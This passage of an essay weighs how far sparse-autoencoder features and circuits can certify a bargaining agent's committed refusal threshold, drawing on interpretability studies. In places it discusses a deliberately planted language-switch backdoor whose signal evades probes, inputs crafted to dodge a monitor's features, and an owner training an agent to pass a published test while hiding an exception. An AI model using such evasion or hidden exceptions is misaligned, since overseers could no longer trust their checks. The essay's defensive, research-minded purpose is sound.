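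The circuits looked different, and in the largest model even two circuits extracted from fresh samples of the same frequency band shared only about 39% of their combined connections. But connections found in only one band's circuits helped on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between bands also worked, which suggests that the models process common and rare words in the same way.

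Each circuit also passed strong tests on its own. Removing it reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to almost zero in the others. In the larger models, corrupting everything outside the circuit left at least 80% of the original accuracy. Different circuits can all be necessary because removing any of them also removes most of the core. An inspector could therefore show that a circuit is necessary and sufficient without showing that it is the only one that would pass these tests.

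The two papers are compatible. Méloux and colleagues count explanations that propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Makou and colleagues show that different lists of connections can perform the same computation, but they don't identify a unique algorithm for it. Their tests can detect a real difference, since the same procedure separated two rules in small transformers trained to use both. If two SAEs suggest different latents behind the refusal, the inspector should test each set on the cases that produced the other before concluding that the agent has two mechanisms. It is still unknown whether circuits made of SAE features vary in the same way, because the tested circuits consisted of attention heads and MLPs.

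### Experiments on language models' choices

The experiment closest to the bargaining agent case is in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026). They had Llama 3.1 8B play the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of 100 units to give to another. On average, the model gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when an otherwise identical prompt described it as selfish.

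The researchers used a public set of SAEs to select 2,048 features that consistently distinguished the selfish prompt from the generous one across eight variations in wording and amounts. They then patched values from one prompt into the other. The largest effect came from a group of 328 features that were relatively more active on multi-step reasoning problems. Patching these features' values from the selfish prompt into the generous one reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, over a third of the gap between the prompts. Patching 328 features drawn at random from the less clearly classified candidates reduced it by 0.6 points.

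A steering direction built from the selected features also changed the model's decisions in other games. In the Trust Game, the model's average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with positive steering and fell to 2.8% with negative steering. In the Ultimatum Game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, steering changed the smallest offer that the model would accept. Steering hardly changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it did not simply make every number larger or smaller.

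This is good evidence that changing these features is enough to shift the model's choices. It is weaker evidence about any one latent, because the researchers changed hundreds at a time, across many layers. It also doesn't show that the model needs these features to give generously.

*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* tested single features in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Gemma 2B defected 22% of the time on average when steered in one direction along a "sacrifice" feature, and 69% when steered in the other. Llama 3 8B defected 47% and 75% of the time when steered along a feature about good and bad faith. The paper describes the Llama result as a 28-point reduction, but the unsteered model defected about 70% of the time, so steering reduced defection by about 23 points from that baseline.

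The labels were a poor guide to which features would affect the decision. A Gemma feature for "trust" did not activate on the game's prompt, and steering with it only moved the defection rate between 47% and 50%. Some of the largest effects may be due to chance, because the search covered 2,339 features in Gemma 2B alone.

None of these studies reports a test with a dictionary trained from another seed. Zhang and colleagues used one public release, *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* used one public SAE per model, and Joad and colleagues used public SAEs to steer refusal with groups of ten latents. It is therefore unknown whether another run would contain a "sacrifice" latent, or whether steering with it would have the same effect. Some of Li's strong matches failed, which is a reason not to assume so. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language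 Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, also identified latents that influence refusal in two chat models. This is further evidence that SAE features can change decisions, but it does not settle whether they survive retraining.

Researchers can also find a feature without a dictionary. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found one direction in Llama 3 8B by comparing average activations in contrasting prompts. By setting the activation's component along that direction at a single token and layer, they moved the model steadily from certain defection to near-certain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The effect persisted when they renamed the game or rescaled the payoffs. It disappeared when they replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels, so the direction controlled the model's response to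 those words rather than to the structure of the game. A low-offer latent could depend on the word "offer" in the same way.

### Telling use from mere presence

An intervention shows what happens when somebody changes a signal. Whether ordinary variation in the signal affects the choice is a separate question. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, studied this in 144 simple games. They trained linear probes on the activations to predict how strongly the payoffs favoured the action game theory prescribes, and found this information in all four models they tested.

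A strong incentive could independently produce both a strong internal signal and the prescribed choice, so a correlation between the two does not show that the signal controls the choice. Ferraz and colleagues therefore controlled for the actual incentive and tested whether the signal still predicted the choice. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, an increase of one standard deviation in the signal went with about five percentage points more prescribed choices. The base version made almost the same choices but showed no reliable relationship between the signal and the choice.

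The inspector can do the same with the low-offer latent by comparing offers of the same size. If the latent's value varies between 5 and 7 on different messages that all offer 20%, the agent should be more likely to refuse when the value is higher. This test needs some variation in the decision, so it works best on offers near 40% or on the agent's refusal probabilities. It can't replace ablation, because the wording of a message could affect both the latent and the decision.

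In a more demanding test, the inspector holds the message fixed and varies the latent. With the offer at 20%, the inspector sets the latent to 9, 6, 2 and 0, the values it normally has at offers of 10%, 20%, 35% and 40%. If the latent controls the decision, the agent should refuse at the first three values and accept at the last. The inspector then repeats this with an offer of 50%, where raising the latent to 2 should be enough to make the agent refuse. To measure how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activation at all, the inspector does the same with randomly chosen latents whose contributions are the same size. The third party then runs the same series with the matching latent from its own SAE.

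In a negotiation with several rounds, the inspector also has to let the talks continue after each intervention. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a changed action alters the history that later decisions depend on. Suppose removing the latent makes the agent accept 20 coins in a trial round. The other side may then offer 10 in the next round, and the agent may refuse for a reason unrelated to the latent, such as the drop from the previous offer. A test that replays the old transcript with only one answer changed would miss this refusal.

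## Deciding what may be certified about a committed decision

After the reruns and interventions, the inspector has to write a finding that the other side can act on. The statement "This feature governs the decision" contains four separate claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

How good the evidence has to be depends on what the other side will do with it. Suppose the agent is certain to accept 40 of 100 coins, which leaves the other side with 60. An offer of 20 leaves 80 if the agent accepts and nothing if it refuses, so it beats an offer of 40 only if the agent accepts more than 75% of the time. An offer of 39 leaves 61, so the agent would have to accept it more than 98.4% of the time. Fairly rough evidence that the agent would refuse less than 40 is therefore enough to make 40 the right offer. Someone who needs the agent never to do a particular harmful thing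 would need much better evidence, because one exception could do serious damage.

### Does the feature belong to the network?

Suppose the inspector trains $N$ new SAEs and finds a match for the low-offer latent in every one. If the latent's reappearance probability is $p$, this happens with probability $p^N$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/N}$$

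| New runs | Lower bound if all match | Lower bound if one fails to match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, so each dictionary can be compared with eight others. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96, which allows 95 comparisons. With only eight comparisons, a latent that was found in all of them could still be missing from almost a third of new runs.

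The bound is the lowest value that fits the results reasonably well, and the true value is probably higher. In GPT-2, most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never when the dictionary was retrained, so a latent that matches eight times out of eight is more likely to be one of the very stable ones than to have a 0.7 probability of reappearing. But that pattern describes whole dictionaries trained on web text, and a low-offer latent may not follow it.

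Choosing the latent after seeing the new runs can inflate the bound. Suppose each of 20 candidate latents has a reappearance probability of 0.5. There is a 7.5% chance that at least one reappears in all eight runs. An inspector who then picked that one would report a lower bound of 0.69 for a latent whose true probability is 0.5.

Even a bound of 0.97 applies only to one training recipe, so it does not cover a third party who uses different text, another dictionary size or another type of SAE. To cover more recipes, the inspector can agree with the third party on a list of acceptable texts, sizes and sparsity levels, then draw the settings for each run at random from that list. The bound then applies to recipes drawn from the list in the same way.

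Retraining the dictionary, however many times, can't show that the latent controls the decision. A latent for the percent sign might match in 95 runs out of 95 and have nothing to do with the refusal. If the low-offer latent matches in every run and does not appear when the inspector randomizes the agent's weights, the inspector can say that this recipe reliably finds the latent in this agent, and that the latent depends on something the agent learned. The inspector still can't say that the latent is one of the agent's own units, since every run could contain the same absorbed version of it.

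### Does it cover every refusal?

The same formula works for coverage. Suppose the inspector has settled on two latents, the general one and the one for known partners, and then collects 200 new refusals. If at least one of them fires on each refusal, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the two latents cover at least 98.5% of refusals of this kind. The 200 refusals that revealed the known-partner latent don't count, because the inspector used them to choose it. More refusals would raise the figure, but never to 100%.

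The inspector also used a linear probe to look for low offers that the latents miss, but a probe can miss some too. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers deliberately built in a harmless backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German after a fixed three-word trigger. Earlier work had traced the French trigger's signal through the 8-billion-parameter model and found that, in the middle layers, it travels in a subspace that ordinary language probes miss. The bargaining agent might likewise represent some low offers in a way that a probe trained on plain messages doesn't detect. Starting from the agent's refusals is therefore safer than starting from the offers that the probe flags.

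### Does changing it change the decision?

The evidence can be strongest here because the inspector can test the latent's effect directly. Suppose the agent's answers change as predicted when the inspector sets the latent to 9, 6, 2 and 0, random latents of the same strength have no effect, and the agent still summarizes contracts normally. Then the latent influences the decision on the messages tested.

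"Governs" is stronger than "influences" because it suggests that nothing else could produce or prevent the refusal. An inspector can search thoroughly for other routes, find none, and still have missed one. Barez and colleagues give an example from small networks trained on group operations, of which adding hours on a clock is a simple case. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of how these networks work. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that includes them. Careful researchers needed three attempts to explain networks this simple, so an inspector shouldn't be too confident of having found every route to a refusal in a language model.

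### Will it hold when the real talks begin?

A commitment lasts only as long as the weights, so the inspector should first record exactly which weights file they examined. The other side then needs some assurance that the negotiating model will run from this file, with the same instructions and settings.

The agent's own statements are a poor substitute. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small language models that learned to bargain through reinforcement learning. In a job-interview game, the share of messages with commitment language rose from 2% to 43%. The models also rejected offers more often and conceded more slowly. But they still conceded, so an agent that writes "this is my final offer" may have no fixed threshold.

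A harder case is when the committed decision concerns a situation that is almost absent from the SAE's training text, because rare features are often the least stable. Antoun and colleagues compared SAEs trained on two text mixtures, in which triggered examples made up about 0.02% and about 1%. They measured how well a feature distinguished triggered prompts from other text using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. For the French trigger at layer 15 of the larger model, JumpReLU SAEs had a median F1 of 0.324 on the first mixture and 1.000 on the second. The best score on the first mixture was 0.946, so a good detector was possible even there. The runs differed in their settings as well as their text, so this isn't a clean test of stability.

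The richer text also made the behaviour easier to remove. Switching off all the candidate features lowered the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French by at most 38 percentage points with SAEs trained on the first mixture, and by at most 79 with SAEs trained on the second.

Adding more negotiations to the training text helps only with situations the inspector thinks of. Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers, but an inspector may not. If the bargaining agent makes an exception for buyers who use a certain phrase, and that phrase never appears in the text, the SAE cannot learn a latent for it.

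Could the inspector rule out such exceptions by showing that the remaining features hardly matter on ordinary text? Suppose a feature matters only in one situation, which accounts for a share $q$ of all tokens, and removing it raises the loss there by $\Delta$. The average loss then rises by

$$q\,\Delta$$

If $q$ is one in a million and $\Delta$ is 5, the average rises by only 0.000005, too little to notice. Yet a rise of 5 means that the model gives the correct token less than a hundredth of its former probability. With the same $q$, an average effect below 0.001 shows only that $\Delta$ is below 1,000, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

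Testing the agent's behaviour has the same weakness. If the agent accepts a low offer in one negotiation out of 100,000, the inspector needs about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to estimate the probability of outputs this rare or rarer, down to one in a billion, because plain sampling isn't feasible. But the estimate is for inputs from a specified distribution, and nobody knows the distribution of real negotiations.

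One could instead calculate the probability from the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) suggests that this could help train a model to avoid a dangerous event it has never encountered. So far the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks with random weights, not for an agent that has learned to bargain.

The agent's owner may also want the inspector to find a commitment that isn't there. Barez and colleagues warn that people who know which features a monitor uses can write inputs that avoid them, and that capable models may learn to represent information in ways that resist analysis. If the inspector publishes the test in advance, the owner could in principle train the agent to pass it while keeping an exception to the commitment. Keeping some of the test negotiations secret until the owner has handed over the weights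 would help prevent this.

### How much researchers think features can support

Some researchers hoped that a complete list of a model's features would let them check, for example, that the model never lies. Paulo and Belrose think their results count against this. They see an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as an exhaustive list of what the model uses. If they are right, an inspector can't certify an absence. If a dictionary had no latent for "accept this low offer anyway", that would be weak evidence that the agent never does this.

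Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They concede that not every feature will reappear after retraining, but they think well-chosen training can make dictionaries agree closely. They also argue that a useful decomposition becomes much more useful when its parts are stable. They accept features from a single run for exploration, but for claims about safety they want researchers to define how much stability is enough and then verify it.

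The two groups disagree mainly about how consistent better training can make the features. An inspector with one latent needn't settle this, because the repetition bound measures that latent's stability directly. The bound also makes Song and colleagues' demand specific. For example, the two sides could agree to call a latent stable if its lower bound is at least 0.86, which means 20 matches in 20 new runs.

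If the inspector follows Leask and colleagues in choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, the inspector should pick the size that best predicts refusals. The inspector has to choose the size on one set of negotiations and test it on another, because the best of eight sizes will look better on the data used to choose it than on new data.

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to describe SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, and to give more weight to findings that hold across several types of SAE. When the concept is known in advance, as it is with low offers, they think supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable. They regard interpretability as one safeguard among several, not as a guarantee. As evidence that it can help, they cite work in which a model's activations revealed deceptive behaviour that behavioural tests had missed.

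The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, as other safety-critical industries often must. This conclusion applies to general-purpose systems that may receive any input. An agent that divides 100 coins is an easier case, and an inspector can give quantified assurances about it, but only for negotiations like the ones tested.

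### Does the inspector need a unique feature at all?

One might reply that uniqueness is the wrong standard, because the other side wants to know whether the agent will refuse 20 coins, not which latents a dictionary contains. If every adequate dictionary leads to the same prediction, the differences between them are harmless.

This moves the comparison from directions to decisions, which matter to the other side, and it would let the inspector ignore splitting and many failed matches. But it depends on what "adequate" means, as Antoun and colleagues' results show. On the text with more triggers, both of their SAE types contained excellent detectors of the French trigger at layer 15, with a median F1 of 1.000 for JumpReLU and 0.988 for Matryoshka SAEs. But adding a selected feature made the model continue up to 89% of ordinary English prompts in French with JumpReLU, and only 2% with Matryoshka.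 Removing the candidate features lowered the rate on triggered prompts by up to 79 percentage points with JumpReLU and 6 with Matryoshka.

If detecting the trigger is enough to make a dictionary adequate, adequate dictionaries give different verdicts on whether removing the selected features will stop the French output. Requiring that the features also control the behaviour would make the verdicts agree by definition, so their agreement would not be evidence of anything. The inspector needs a standard of adequacy defined without reference to the verdict. For example, a dictionary could count as adequate if the agent still makes the same decisions when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction of them.

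The two results are compatible. The JumpReLU result shows that some directions at that layer can suppress the switch, while the Matryoshka result shows only that the researchers didn't find any with that type of SAE. An inspector should therefore give a successful intervention more weight than a failed one, provided that the controls rule out a general disturbance.

Dictionaries trained with the same recipe can also differ. When Li removed matching latents in different SAEs, the effects were similar for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting. But some latents failed more often than others. If every latent had the same chance of matching, only 0.02%, 2.9% and 24% of latents in the three settings would have had similar effects in all four other SAEs. The actual shares were 8%, 33% and 57%. So some latents have effects that carry over reliably, and the inspector can test whether the low-offer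 latent is one of them.

Nobody can train every adequate dictionary, so the inspector has to use a sample. The repetition bound applies if the inspector counts a run as a success only when the SAE meets the standard for adequacy, it contains a matching latent, and removing that latent stops the refusal. Twenty successes in 20 runs would show, with 95% confidence, that at least 86% of runs from the same recipe would also succeed. This figure is more useful than a match rate because it also reflects whether the latent affects the decision.

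The prediction could still be wrong when the dictionaries agree. All 20 could support the rule about what the agent gets while the agent follows the rule about what the other side keeps. The prediction would then fail once a mediator takes a share.

The most serious objection, I think, is that the dictionaries may be unnecessary if only the prediction matters. Suppose the simple rule "refuse below 40%" correctly predicts the agent's answer in 95 of 100 new negotiations. The dictionaries help only if they correctly predict more than 95. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which current interpretability tools gave automated investigators no clear advantage over behavioural testing alone. The inspector should therefore write down the dictionaries' predictions before running the agent and compare them with those of the simple rule. If the dictionaries' predictions are no more accurate, the inspector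 can still use the dictionaries to study how the agent decides, but shouldn't present them as extra evidence of what it will do.

### A statement to sign and a statement to refuse

Suppose all the tests go well. The inspector could then sign something like this:

> The inspector examined the agent whose weights file and instructions are attached. Both sides agreed on a pool of written, single-round offers to divide 100 coins. The inspector drew 300 offers below 40 and 300 offers of 40 or more at random from the pool. The agent refused all the low offers and accepted all the others. With 95% confidence for each figure, it refuses at least 99% of the low offers in the pool and accepts at least 99% of the others. The inspector then trained 20 new SAEs by the attached recipe, each with a new seed and data order. Each contained a match for a low-offer latent that the inspector had chosen beforehand.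 In each SAE, removing the match lowered the refusal rate on low offers by at least 50 percentage points, while removing random latents of the same strength lowered it by at most 2. With 95% confidence, at least 86% of SAEs trained by this recipe would give this result. The inspector did not test mediators, several rounds of bargaining or long contracts. The agent may have other routes to a refusal.

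The results are invented, but the bounds follow from them. Each of the three bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. If the two sides want 95% confidence in all three together, the inspector has to lower the bounds to 98.6% for the two kinds of offer and 81% for the SAEs.

The 99% is also an average over the pool. If offers of exactly 39 make up 1% of the low offers and the agent accepts all of them, the agent would still pass the test about 5% of the time. Since 39 is the low offer the other side has most reason to try, the inspector should test offers near the threshold separately.

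The last paragraph of the statement resembles a proposal by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They want whoever decides to deploy an AI system to sign a statement that they understand the system well enough to make that decision. The signer would have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The signer would also list what they don't understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues worked out what such statements and tests could look like for two scenarios, but have not yet tried the tests on decision-makers.

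They also ask signers to identify simplifications that are false but "true enough" for the decision. "The low-offer feature" may be one. If the agent uses several overlapping signals, treating them as one feature doesn't harm someone choosing between offers of 20 and 40, but it could harm someone who plans to edit the agent by deleting that feature.

The inspector should refuse to sign this version:

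> The low-offer feature governs the agent's decision. The agent will refuse any offer below 40 coins, and no other feature could change its answer.

"The low-offer feature" implies that there is a single such feature and that every good dictionary would find it. "Governs" implies that there are no other routes, which the inspector can't establish, and "any offer" covers offers involving mediators, long contracts and secret phrases. The claim that no other feature could change the answer is the least defensible, because it covers everything the inspector did not find. Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly where one searched. The inspector could write that, of the 500 latents most active on low offers, only the low-offer latent changed the answer when removed. Someone else could check that by repeating the search.

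The other side can choose what to offer without the stronger statement. If the real talks resemble the pool and the agent refuses 99% of offers of 20, offering 20 earns the other side 0.8 coins on average, while offering 40 earns at least 59.4.
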